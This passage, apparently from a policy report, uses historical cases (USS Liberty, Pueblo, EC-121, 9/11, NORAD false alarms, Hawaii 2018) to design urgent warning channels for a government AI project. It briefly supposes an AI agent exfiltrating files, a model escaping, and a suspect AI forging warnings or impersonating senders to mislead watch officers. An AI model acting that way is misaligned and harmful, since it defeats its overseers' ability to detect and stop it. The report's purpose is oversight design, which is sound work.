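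Good faith should depend on what the sender knew at the time. The rule should protect a technician who misreads a log at 3 a.m., but not one who invents an entry. Even a generous rule can protect senders only partly, because managers can promise not to punish a false alarm but can't stop colleagues from being annoyed about it. Bienefeld and Grote's respondents worried about relationships as well as punishment. The watch center could help by thanking people for false alarms and telling them what it found.

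### Sending without approval

Suppose that half of observers speak up, as in the airline survey, and that four managers then have to approve each warning. If each manager has a 20 percent chance of removing the urgency, the share of warnings that arrive intact is:

0.5 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 20 percent

Letting observers send warnings directly raises the chance of delivery to 50 percent. Persuading every observer to speak up, but still requiring approval from all four managers, raises it to only 41 percent. Training observers to speak up would help more if there were fewer managers or if managers were more willing to pass warnings on, but removing an approval step is much easier than changing how people behave.

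Direct sending would have got the *Pueblo* analyst's words out of the building, but it wouldn't have made the Navy act on them, as the *Banner* warning shows. It wouldn't have helped Flight 52, because the first officer could already speak directly to the controllers and his captain had ordered him to declare an emergency.

Some people also want a supervisor's approval because it spreads the responsibility. They should be free to ask for advice, as long as this doesn't delay the warning. A project could let staff call the watch center and their supervisor at the same time, so that a nervous technician has support without waiting for permission.

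### Whistleblower law

Legal protection against retaliation helps people who expose misconduct their employer wants to hide, but it would have made little difference in either of these cases. As far as Sheck's account shows, the analyst's colleagues did not threaten him with dismissal. They told him the message would never get out, then helped him write a weaker one. Because a lawsuit takes months or years, legal protection would help a fast channel mainly by reassuring people before they need to use it.

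California's SB 53 gives AI workers some whistleblower protection, but Congress has not passed a federal law specifically to protect them. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a Senate bill, would prohibit employment discrimination against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on May 15, 2025, with cosponsors from both parties, and MeriTalk reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu would lead a companion bill in the House.

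Chuck Grassley's office argued in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourages staff from going to the government. It also announced that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill. But two legislative trackers, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* and WTFVote's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, list no action since the Senate referred the bill to that committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

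Many people on a government AI project would probably be contractors, and contractors with security clearances have weaker protection. The main whistleblower law for employees of federal contractors, 41 U.S.C. 4712, largely excludes those who work for intelligence agencies. A separate law has covered them since 2018, but it relies on the executive branch for enforcement. The government can also suspend a contractor's clearance, which may end the job without a formal firing. Since the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* in 1988, courts have been very reluctant to review the merits of clearance decisions.

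A ban on employment discrimination might not cover clearance decisions. Secrecy also limits whom contractors can tell, since sharing classified details with a journalist or an uncleared lawyer may be a crime. A fast channel inside the classified network would at least give contractors a lawful place to send a warning.

### Dissent procedures

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's three-person review panel is meant for disputes between informed people. The panel has to study the evidence, hear both sides and write a decision. This is a good way to settle whether a model's safety tests are adequate, but if an agent is copying files to an outside server, a watch center has to act before anyone could choose the panel's members. A technician who notices the copying needs an urgent channel and perhaps the authority to stop the agent.

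A panel would have had more than three weeks to examine the *Pueblo* dispute, in which the analyst and the Navy disagreed about the risk of a planned voyage. However, a panel inside NSA could not have overruled the Navy.

The government had a formal route for objections between agencies. According to Sheck, NSA's director voted each month on proposed reconnaissance missions, and an objection went to the Joint Chiefs and, if they overruled it, to higher officials. But the director could object only on technical grounds, such as whether a ship would collect useful signals. Sheck said the vote did not cover safety, although a worried director might raise it informally by phone. A dissent procedure for a government AI project should therefore cover risks in other agencies' and companies' work, and its decisions should go to someone with authority over all of them.

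The two routes also need to be connected. If a panel learns that the disputed danger has become imminent, it should call the watch center. If the watch center receives a complaint about policy, it should pass the complaint to the dissent procedure instead of rejecting it.

### The case for review

Reviewers sometimes have good reasons for softening or stopping a warning. They may know that a suspicious event was part of a scheduled test, or that another team has already dealt with it. The rewritten *Pueblo* message included the fact that NSA had no evidence of North Korean vessels harassing ships more than 12 miles from the coast. Any official judging the risk would have wanted to know this, even though it turned out to be a poor guide to what would happen.

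Unreviewed warnings can also serve the sender's interests. A contractor could report a competitor's model, and an employee who expected to be fired could raise an alarm hoping for legal protection. Someone who had lost an argument about the pace of training could describe the disagreement as an emergency. Even honest warnings can be disruptive. If the Navy had canceled every patrol that worried an analyst, it would have canceled the *Banner*'s, which turned out to be harmless.

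These are good reasons to review warnings, but managers can review them after they are sent. The watch center would receive the originator's exact words immediately. Managers could then add comments under their own names, but could not edit the original or hold it back. Harvey could have sent the fact about the 12 miles in a second message, and the Joint Chiefs could have weighed it against the analyst's fears.

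The named record would also help with dishonest warnings. If a contractor reported the same competitor five times and the watch center found nothing each time, someone could investigate the contractor, though the watch center should still answer a sixth call.

Later review can't undo an action already taken, such as shutting down a computing center. The higher bar for drastic responses helps because it gives a manager who thinks a warning is mistaken a few minutes to explain why.

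## How urgent messages were lost or delivered late, 1967 to 2001

A plainly worded warning can still fail after it is sent. Operators may misroute it, an address list may omit the people who need it, or a headquarters may receive it and delay acting. Records from four American emergencies are detailed enough to time many of these delays. In three of them, foreign forces attacked or captured an American ship or aircraft that was collecting intelligence. Those three incidents led to a congressional inquiry, the House Armed Services Investigating Subcommittee's *Review of Department of Defense worldwide communications* (1971), according to The Liberty Incident's *House Armed Services Committee Investigation*. The fourth was the attack of September 11, 2001.

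### USS *Liberty*, June 1967

When Israel and Egypt went to war on June 5, 1967, the US Sixth Fleet ordered its ships and aircraft to stay at least 100 miles from the coasts of the countries at war. The USS *Liberty*, a signals intelligence ship, joined the fleet just after midnight on June 7, but nobody applied the order to it. Its own orders let it come within 12.5 nautical miles of Egypt and 6.5 of Israel.

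Later on June 7, the Joint Chiefs of Staff decided to move the *Liberty* farther away. They and three commands below them sent five messages, but none had reached the ship when Israeli forces attacked it at 12:10 on June 8, killing 34 of the crew. NSA's *Remember the Liberty* reprints the House subcommittee's account of what happened to each message. All times are Greenwich Mean Time.

| Sender | Released | What happened | Broadcast to the ship |
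|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs (stay 20 miles from Egypt, 15 from Israel) | June 7, 22:41 | Waited at the Pentagon for more than 14 hours, then went to the Philippines by mistake | June 8, 21:35 |
| Joint Chiefs (stay 100 miles away) | June 8, 01:10 | Went to the Philippines by mistake, then to Fort Meade | Never |
| Naval Forces Europe | 04:55 | Reached the Sixth Fleet, but the sender did not address it to the ship | Never |
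| European Command | 06:25 | One copy vanished at a relay station in Germany, and the other passed slowly through several more stations | 16:46 |
| Sixth Fleet | 09:17 | Waited on the flagship, then went to Greece by mistake | 15:25 |

A civilian clerk at the Army's communications center in the Pentagon put the wrong routing code on the ship's copy of the second message, which sent it to a Navy station in the Philippines. Operators there noticed the error and sent the message on toward Morocco within an hour. The new route ran back through the Pentagon, where clerks misread the corrected code and sent the message to NSA at Fort Meade. Staff there filed it and did nothing more.

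The order had reached the hub of CRITICOMM, the government's fastest network, but that network carried urgent intelligence, not orders to ships. Nothing in the subcommittee's account suggests that anyone had asked the *Liberty* to acknowledge the order. Under the Air Force's current rule, a unit seeks help if nobody acknowledges its report within five minutes. That rule would have revealed the loss with hours left to resend the order.

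Precedence didn't help much either. The Joint Chiefs marked the first message "priority", the third-highest of four levels, and the second "immediate", one level below the top. The ship's copy of the "immediate" message still waited two hours and 25 minutes at the Pentagon. The Department of Defense said that messages of equal or higher precedence were ahead of it, but could not produce any record of them. On the Sixth Fleet's flagship, the final order was competing with one "flash" and seven other "immediate" messages, so its precedence could do little to speed it up.

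An officer for the Joint Chiefs had also telephoned the headquarters of Naval Forces Europe at 23:50 on June 7 and told the duty officer to keep the ship 100 miles away. Staff there drafted an order but held it until they had written confirmation. A copy of the Joint Chiefs' message arrived at 03:12, and the headquarters acted after another phone call, from European Command, at 03:25. The Sixth Fleet acknowledged its instructions at 04:45. It then took more than four hours to release an order to the ship, and sent it as an ordinary written message although a voice circuit was available.

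| Stage after the first phone call | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Forces Europe holds the order | 23:50 | 03:25 | 3 h 35 min |
| It contacts the Sixth Fleet | 03:25 | 04:45 | 1 h 20 min |
| The Sixth Fleet holds the order | 04:45 | 09:17 | 4 h 32 min |
| The written order travels to the ship's broadcast | 09:17 | 15:25 | 6 h 8 min |
| Total | 23:50 | 15:25 | 15 h 35 min |

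The subcommittee called the episode "one of the most incredible failures of communications" in the department's history. But the two headquarters held the order for eight hours and seven minutes, slightly more than half of the total time. If the network had been instantaneous but the headquarters just as slow, the order would have gone out to the ship at 07:57. If the headquarters had passed it on immediately over the same slow network, it would have gone out at 07:18. Either way, the *Liberty* would have had more than four hours to move before the attack.

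A voice order at 04:45 would have been better still. At 12 knots, a ship 12.5 miles from the coast needs about seven hours and 18 minutes to travel the 87.5 miles to the 100-mile line, and the *Liberty* would have had seven hours and 25 minutes. The failure therefore began at the acting step, when two headquarters had the order and didn't pass it on. Slow delivery then used up the remaining time.

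NSA's director, General Marshall Carter, told his communications chief to correct the agency's own procedures wherever it could learn from "this debacle". But according to an NSA history, the Pentagon's first inquiry was mainly about the networks that carry commands, so few of its recommendations applied to NSA. Seven months later, an emergency tested NSA's own network.

### USS *Pueblo*, January 1968

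Around noon on January 23, 1968, North Korean patrol boats ordered the USS *Pueblo* to stop, less than four weeks after NSA had sent its softened warning about the ship's mission. The *Pueblo* reported the order by radio. During and immediately after the capture, naval commands put five messages into CRITICOMM, which any command could do by marking a message "X CRITIC". Carter read the first of them one hour and 39 minutes after the event, according to NSA's general counsel, Roy Banner, in *Memorandum for the Record on the Secret Pueblo Hearings*.

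That figure covers the whole time from the confrontation at sea to a general reading a page near midnight, so it doesn't show which step took longest. NSA logged a CRITIC from the Navy's command in Japan as arriving at Fort Meade at 11:45 p.m. (1:45 p.m. in Korea). If this was the message that Carter read, most of the delay occurred before it reached NSA, either on the ship, at the command in Japan or on the network between them.

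At a secret hearing in January 1969, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee asked Carter if he had any criticism of the CRITIC network. Carter said that it was outdated and that NSA was using makeshift equipment until it could get automatic switches approved and installed. The Pentagon had identified the need for these switches almost ten years earlier, in 1959. As a director who wanted new equipment, Carter had a reason to criticize the old, but his account fits the slow delivery.

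Some time was lost before anyone sent a message. The *Pueblo* carried the most advanced listening equipment the United States had, but its two Korean linguists were out of practice and couldn't follow fast radio conversations. NSA later concluded that qualified linguists would have understood 20 minutes before the first shots that the patrol boats were maneuvering to fire. Mobley reports that perhaps 80 percent of the ship's secret documents and 95 percent of its code equipment survived the crew's hurried attempt to destroy them. Twenty more minutes of warning might have reduced that loss more than a faster message to Washington could have.

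A faster message probably would not have saved the ship. Mobley notes that the United States had no forces or plans immediately available for a rescue, so the decisive failure was in the response to the warning. After the CRITIC arrived, Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, called NSA to ask which command procedures applied, and NSA referred him to the Joint Chiefs. The log also records that NSA was still readdressing material about the incident to the White House at 4:30 a.m., almost five hours after the first CRITIC.

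### The EC-121, April 1969

On April 15, 1969, a North Korean fighter shot down a US Navy EC-121, a slow propeller plane collecting intelligence over the Sea of Japan with 31 people aboard. NSA's *The National Security Agency and the EC-121 Shootdown* (1989) reconstructs it almost minute by minute. Times are again in Greenwich Mean Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:35 | An Air Force listening post begins to track two North Korean fighters |
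| About 04:38 | The post starts sending warnings to the plane |
| 04:45 | It reports the fighters to 43 addressees, and an Air Force general in South Korea orders two American fighters to take off |
| 04:47 | The North Korean fighter probably shoots down the plane |
| 05:00 | The plane does not answer a Navy ground station's hourly radio check |
| 05:04 | The two American fighters take off |
| 05:44 | The listening post sends a CRITIC |
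| 05:50 | The White House receives it |
| 06:01 | The plane's squadron learns of the CRITIC |
| 06:44 | The squadron hears that a rescue plane is in the air |
| About 09:00 | Henry Kissinger telephones President Nixon |

Nobody knows whether the crew heard the warnings. Air Force reconnaissance planes had equipment that automatically confirmed receipt of messages, and the Joint Chiefs had approved it for this purpose in March 1968. The Navy had not installed it, partly because of the cost. After the shootdown, a naval board of inquiry recommended it for all reconnaissance aircraft.

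The US Pacific Command wrongly reported that the plane had acknowledged the warnings, and this claim reached Nixon. NSA later found that the acknowledgement came from an operator at a relay station in Japan, who confirmed each warning before broadcasting it to the plane. An acknowledgement from a relay proves only that the message reached the relay. In an AI project, an automatic reply from a mail server would be just as misleading if the watch officer had not read the warning.

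Even a crew that heard the first warning would have had only about nine minutes. At its top speed of 220 knots, the plane could fly 33 nautical miles in that time, and one of the jets was already within about 50 miles. The plane couldn't outrun a jet, so its best chance was to dive below the enemy's radar.

#### The squadron missing from the list

The 04:45 report went to 43 addressees, but not to the plane's squadron or to the Navy ground station that was in contact with it. The listening post's second follow-up, at 05:20, also left them out, so the ground station did not know that fighters had approached the plane. It tried to reach the crew ten times, beginning with the 05:00 check, but wasn't especially worried because radio contact at that distance was often poor. A duty officer at the squadron, who suspected a problem after picking up the warnings broadcast from Japan, spent about half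 an hour calling the relay station for news.

Once the squadron saw the CRITIC, it asked for a search within ten minutes. The omission delayed the search by up to 76 minutes, from 04:45 to 06:01. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The EC-121 “Deep Sea 129” Shootdown*, an earlier search would not have saved anyone, though nobody could have known that at the time. The chairman of the House subcommittee that investigated the loss blamed the delay on fragmented authority among the military units involved. Each unit had some of the information, but the one most likely to order a search had to wait for a message meant for Washington.

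#### Fifty-five minutes of doubt

The listening post took 55 minutes after the shootdown to conclude that the fighter had probably shot down the plane. This was difficult to establish because a pilot who dived to escape would also have disappeared from radar. The staff replotted the tracks, called other listening posts and asked whether anyone had heard from the plane. A watch office at NSA recommended sending a CRITIC immediately. The post reached its conclusion at 05:42 and sent the message two minutes later.

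The *Washington Post* called the hour's delay intolerable and compared it with the 30 minutes of warning the country could expect before a missile attack. NSA replied that the message was on time because the ten-minute limit started only when the listening post judged a shootdown probable. Its rules also gave recipients two minutes to acknowledge a CRITIC. Measuring the delay from the shootdown, as the newspaper did, is more useful to anyone who needs to respond to a danger.

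Under the present instruction to send a CRITIC when in doubt, the post could have sent one soon after the plane disappeared from radar at 04:51, noting that the plane might have dived. NSA argued that commanders in the region didn't depend on the CRITIC because they had already received the same facts through faster channels. This was true of the Air Force general who sent up fighters at once, but not of the squadron.

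Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, called the President at about 4 a.m. in Washington, more than three hours after the CRITIC reached the White House. He told Nixon that officials were still putting the facts together. It may have been sensible to let the President sleep until he had something to decide, but the call shows that a message can reach the White House in six minutes and still not reach the President for hours.

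### From several watch offices to one

The CRITIC alerted much of NSA. General John Morrison, who ran the agency's intelligence production, arrived shortly after 2 a.m. and found the information scattered among several watch offices. One office had tracking data from Soviet sources and was ready to issue a follow-up by about 3:30. Another was responsible for North Korea but had only a small night watch that couldn't write reports, so it had to call in its daytime analysts. Morrison wanted one report combining both sets of data, and spent the night walking between distant parts of the building. The combined text took another hour and a half to prepare.

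NSA's *The Formation of NSOC* traces the problem to the agency's creation in 1952. NSA inherited a round-the-clock watch office whose staff did little analysis and called in day workers during a crisis. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the agency added a command center, which absorbed the old watch office. But the analytic departments refused to provide staff for it and kept setting up their own centers. The *Pueblo*'s capture and the Tet Offensive in Vietnam each led to another. The command center's head could speak for the assistant director in charge of production but not for NSA's director, so staff still had to call other senior officials for important decisions at night.

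Morrison proposed a single center after the EC-121 was lost, and the agency argued about it for three years. The department that covered the Soviet Union already had the strongest watch office, and the other departments feared it would control the new center. The National SIGINT Operations Center (NSOC) began limited work in December 1972 with nearly 45 communications circuits. It formally opened on February 21, 1973, and was fully operational that autumn, in time for another Arab-Israeli war. The senior officer on each shift represented the director and had the authority to give orders.

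A center like this would have spared Morrison his walk and probably produced the follow-up much sooner. It might not have shortened the 55 minutes of doubt at the listening post, since NSA's staff had already advised sending a CRITIC. Its most valuable feature may have been an officer who could decide for the director at 3 a.m. The laboratories and companies in a federation such as the Genesis Mission might resist a shared watch center for the same reason NSA's departments did, and years of delay are easier to tolerate when no emergency forces a decision.

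### September 11, 2001

By 2001, the relay itself was very fast. On September 11, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks from the air, issued a CRITIC at 9:49 a.m., and NSA sent it to the wider distribution list three minutes later. By then, hijackers had flown three airliners into buildings. The times come from messages that NSA released, which a former member of the 9/11 Commission's staff analyzes in oredigger61's *Chaos Theory*.

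| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:38 | Air traffic controllers in Boston call NORAD's northeastern sector about a hijacking |
| 8:46 | NORAD orders fighters to take off, and the first airliner hits the World Trade Center |
| 9:03 | The second airliner hits |
| 9:29 | The National Military Command Center opens a conference call |
| 9:37 | The third airliner hits the Pentagon |
| 9:49 | NORAD issues the CRITIC |
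| 9:52 | NSA relays it |
| 10:03 | The fourth airliner crashes in Pennsylvania |
| 10:14 | NSA sends the first follow-up |
| 10:48 | NSA sends the final follow-up |

A Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) log in the Commission's files confirms that the agency's staff received the CRITIC messages and faxed them to the tenth floor of their headquarters. NSA's records put a conference call it held about the CRITIC at 10:13, while the FAA logged the call at 10:20.

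CRITIC was designed for foreign intelligence, and a plane crash in New York did not obviously qualify at 8:46, so the 63 minutes between the first impact and the CRITIC are not a fair test of the system's speed. NORAD had also known about the hijacking for eight minutes when the plane hit. The official procedure would have been much slower, as the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* explains. A controller was supposed to tell a supervisor, who would tell management, who would tell FAA headquarters. A hijack coordinator there would ask the National Military Command Center for an escort plane, the center would seek approval from the Secretary of Defense's office, and the order would then go down NORAD's chain of command.

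That is at least seven handoffs, or 21 minutes if each takes three. The Boston controllers skipped most of them by calling the sector directly, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute* describes. The sector's commander called his general, who told him to launch the fighters and get permission later. This improvised channel produced an order in eight minutes. However, Fox News' *Summary of Flights Hijacked on 9/11* records that the sector did not know where to send the fighters, because the hijackers had switched off the device that identified the plane on radar.

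#### Fast relay of a wrong message

The CRITIC was only two or three lines long. The former Commission staff member had read it during an earlier congressional inquiry and knew that it was inaccurate, as he says many CRITICs are. NSA's notes from its own call at about 10:13 include a false report that a hijacked Boeing 767 from New York's Kennedy airport was heading for Washington. NORAD had passed on a similar report during the Pentagon's conference. The CRITIC may have contained the same error, but nobody outside the government can check because its text is still secret.

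Some errors are unavoidable in urgent messages, but relaying a message spreads its errors as quickly as its accurate details, and corrections follow more slowly. NSA sent its first follow-up 22 minutes after relaying the CRITIC. Two days later, its summary of the episode still gave Kennedy as the fourth airliner's departure airport, though the plane had left from Newark.

The command center's own conference had started with a mistake too. According to the 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes*, the officer in charge said at about 9:30 that American Airlines Flight 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington. The plane had hit the World Trade Center 44 minutes earlier. The FAA was the agency most likely to correct him, but nobody had added it to the call.

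The Department of Defense's *Air Threat Conference and DDO Conference* (2001), a transcript of the calls, shows how hard it was to add the FAA to the conference. NORAD asked three times for someone to confirm that the FAA was on the line. The officer in charge eventually reported that the command center had the FAA on a separate phone but couldn't connect it to the conference. By the time an FAA representative joined, the others were already discussing the crash in Pennsylvania. When asked about aircraft near Washington, the representative had to send someone to another room to find out.

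Voice calls did make some errors easier to correct. A NORAD official reported that the plane that had crashed in Pennsylvania was probably a military aircraft with the call sign Gofer 06. The officer in charge asked several questions, and the official soon corrected the report, saying that the crew of Gofer 06 had seen an airliner go down. NSA had to organize a separate call to ask such questions about the written CRITIC.

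The failure on September 11 came mostly before the CRITIC entered the network, and then in checking its contents. A government AI project could have the same trouble verifying a warning that a model had escaped if the company that supplied the model was missing from the emergency call. Everyone would receive the warning quickly, but the people who could tell whether it was true would not be there.

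### Delay by step

The table shows separately the time before someone sent a message, the time the message spent in the network, and the time that passed after it arrived.

| Message | Before sending | In the network | After arrival | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Liberty*: order to move | Unknown | 7 h 28 min | 8 h 7 min at two headquarters | Acting, then delivery |
| *Pueblo*: first CRITIC | Part of a total of 1 h 39 min | Part of the same total | Part of the same total | Acting, after poor noticing |
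| EC-121: CRITIC to the White House | 57 min | 6 min | About 3 h 10 min until the President knew | Deciding |
| EC-121: alert to the squadron | None after the first report | 76 min, because the address list omitted it | Up to 43 min until a rescue plane was in the air | Sending |
| September 11: CRITIC | 63 min from the first impact | 3 min until NSA relayed it | Unknown | Noticing and checking |

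The two CRITICs with separate network times arrived quickly once sent, so a faster network could have saved only a few minutes in either case. The *Liberty* is the only case here in which slow delivery clearly caused hours of delay, and it involved ordinary military circuits.

These cases can't show how often urgent messages fail. They are well documented because Congress and the armed services investigated after people died or the country lost important secrets. Messages that arrived on time gave them no such reason to investigate. After the EC-121 shootdown, the Joint Chiefs wanted convincing evidence that officials could reach the President quickly, and asked NSA for ten examples. NSA supplied 12 incidents from 1968 and 1969 in which it had issued CRITICs. It chose them to defend the system, so they are biased in the opposite direction. Calculating a failure rate would require the times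 of every CRITIC over some period and a count of the emergencies for which nobody sent one.

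## Checking a warning and acting on it within minutes

An officer who receives an urgent warning has to confirm who sent it, look for independent evidence, decide who should join the call, and choose a reversible first action in case the warning is false. Some of the best records of officers doing this come from NORAD, whose computers falsely reported Soviet missile attacks on November 9, 1979, and on June 3 and 6, 1980.

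### NORAD's three conferences

A Soviet intercontinental missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile from a submarine could have arrived sooner. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* how the military would have detected them. Satellites looked for the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars then tracked the missiles.

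The satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to four command posts. These were NORAD's own, the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, that center's backup in Maryland, and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. NORAD also sent the other three posts its own analysis over separate circuits. If anything looked suspicious, the duty officers held a phone conference and could bring in more senior people in stages.

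| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts | Decide whether the data showed a threat | 3,703 routine, 147 about a possible threat |
| Threat assessment | Also senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judge the threat and start protecting US forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the President | Respond if the threat persisted | 0 |

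The duty officers discussed a possible threat about 37 times for every time they brought in senior officers. They also held about seven conferences a day, so they knew the procedure well, whereas an American embassy practices sending a CRITIC once a year. But such frequent use can make people too used to false alarms. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, who was disturbed by the "complacency" with which officials handled them.

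### A test that looked like an attack

On November 9, 1979, a simulated attack meant for testing got into NORAD's live warning system, which automatically sent it to the other command posts. NORAD's staff couldn't immediately tell that it was false, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). NORAD's screen showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none.

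According to Brown, the conference dismissed the threat in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from when the test data first appeared. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the President would command a nuclear war, without the President aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, contrary to some later accounts.

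After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that tests had not reproduced the failure, which could have come from human error, computer error or both. NORAD built a separate test center, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

Before the new center opened, test data got into the live system twice more, on March 5 and 6, 1980, and no military forces reacted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) explains why the second mistake was harmless. The organizers had told everyone about the test 72 hours in advance and kept a voice line open to all the command posts. When an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, the people watching the screens already knew a test was under way and could ask about it at once.

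### A faulty chip

NORAD constantly tested its circuits to the other command posts by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In June 1980 a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, describes the sequence of events on June 3.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
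|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two missiles, then 200 |
| Less than 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 32 | A threat assessment conference, which followed the first one, ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC's officers phoned NORAD, where the staff had no sign of a launch. The false numbers never appeared on NORAD's own screen because the data for that screen took a different route, so the staff couldn't see what NORAD was sending to everyone else. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

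*False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) told Carter that the command posts recognized the warning as false within two or three minutes. But the June 3 alert lasted about half an hour longer, partly because new false numbers kept appearing. SAC told the crews to shut down their engines but kept them in their aircraft until the alert ended.

NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, with software meant to catch a repeat. On June 6 the error recurred, the software missed it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The officers held a missile display conference two minutes after the first false display, and NORAD immediately rejected the warning. SAC's alert ended after 17 minutes. GAO lists the conference as a threat assessment conference, but Brown and the two senators do not.

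### Independent evidence

Hart and Goldwater found that the officers had three reasons to disbelieve the June warnings. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the numbers differed between command posts. All three reasons depended on having a second source whose data did not pass through the faulty chip. If SAC had received only NORAD's analysis, its officers could have compared it only with their own expectations.

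Comparing sources is less helpful when the sensors have detected something real but harmless. On October 3, 1979, one of three West Coast radars reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile toward Oregon. The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. The following March, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one briefly seemed to be heading for the United States. Another sensor could have confirmed that the missile was real, but only its later path could show where it was going.

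When an AI agent sends a large file to an unfamiliar address, network records can confirm the transfer, but someone who knows the agent's task has to say whether the transfer was part of it. An officer who checks only that the transfer happened may raise a false alarm over a scheduled backup.

### Confirming the sender

The false warnings in June would have passed a check of their origin, since they came from NORAD's equipment over the proper circuits. The phone call was useful because it reached people who could say they knew of no attack. Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, sent the Pentagon a fact sheet on "Voice Tell", a temporary measure that kept a secure telephone line open between the command posts so that officers could immediately overrule false computer data.

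The suspect AI system may have access to the email or chat that carries the warning. It might be able to send a false warning, or to answer the watch officer's question while posing as the sender. As a simple protection, the watch officer can call the named sender on a number from a printed list. If nobody answers, the officer can still pause the suspect agent while trying someone else.

### Who joins the call

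Adding people to a call brings in knowledge and authority, but it takes time and can set off other actions. On June 3 the Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. But Pacific Command had standing instructions to prepare its airborne command post for takeoff whenever such a conference began. The aircraft took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Starting a conference to share information should not automatically set forces in motion.

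Officers may also hesitate to use the highest level. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979), then Brzezinski's military assistant, describes a call he received at 4 a.m. on October 3. He wrote that the rules required the Pentagon's duty officer to start a NUCFLASH call, which would have included Brzezinski, Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it, but the call Odom received was a lower-level one. National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain. No missile existed, but if the warning had been true, the President's advisers would have lost part of that time.

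Hart and Goldwater recommended that the people who judge whether an attack is under way should not be the ones who respond to it. They admitted that this was mostly intuition, because hardly anyone had studied the question, though nobody they asked disagreed. The separation seems sensible for AI too, because a manager who would have to halt an expensive training run has a reason to decide that the warning is false. The call also needs someone who knows the suspect system well, as the absence of an FAA representative showed on September 11.

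### Actions that people can undo

Brown defended SAC's decision to start the engines before anyone had confirmed the warning. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air. Once it kept them all on the ground, it had to prepare them at any sign of an attack, however doubtful, or risk losing them. Senior civilian and military leaders would have had to approve many further steps before SAC sent a bomber to the Soviet Union, and the crews could shut down the engines whenever SAC told them to.

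Opinions differ on how dangerous the false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. In 1985, GAO told a congressional committee that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that a false alarm during a crisis or at the same time as a Soviet missile test might have led to more drastic measures. The records support the senators about what happened, but they can't refute Sagan because none of these alarms occurred during a confrontation between the superpowers.

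An action that one side can reverse can still frighten the other. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He had probably read about it in the press, but in a later alarm Soviet sensors might have detected American aircraft taking off, leading the Soviets to take precautions of their own.

After June, SAC added a quick check before its first action. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) reports that SAC would not raise its readiness until either NORAD expressed enough confidence in the warning or data directly from the sensors supported it. The check took very little time because SAC already received both sets of data. NORAD also changed the format of its circuit test, so a faulty zero could no longer look like a missile.

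### Hawaii's 38 minutes

On January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency told the whole state to take shelter from an incoming ballistic missile. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, traced the false alert to a drill rather than the menu selection error people first suspected (MPR News, 2018). At 8:05 a.m., during a shift change, the night supervisor began the drill without telling the day staff in advance. The recorded message wrongly included the words "This is not a drill", and a warning officer sent a real alert two minutes later.

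The FCC was at first unsure whether the officer had really been mistaken, according to Next TV's *FCC*, but the agency's final report concluded that he had believed the threat was real. The main finding, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, was that he had failed to hear or understand that the exercise was a test. The FCC also blamed inadequate safeguards, including the lack of any plan for correcting a false alert.

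The agency quickly realized its mistake and soon canceled the alert. This stopped equipment from repeating the alert but sent nothing to the people who had already read it. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* records that the first official correction appeared on social media after 13 minutes. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction over the same phone and broadcast systems as the original alert.

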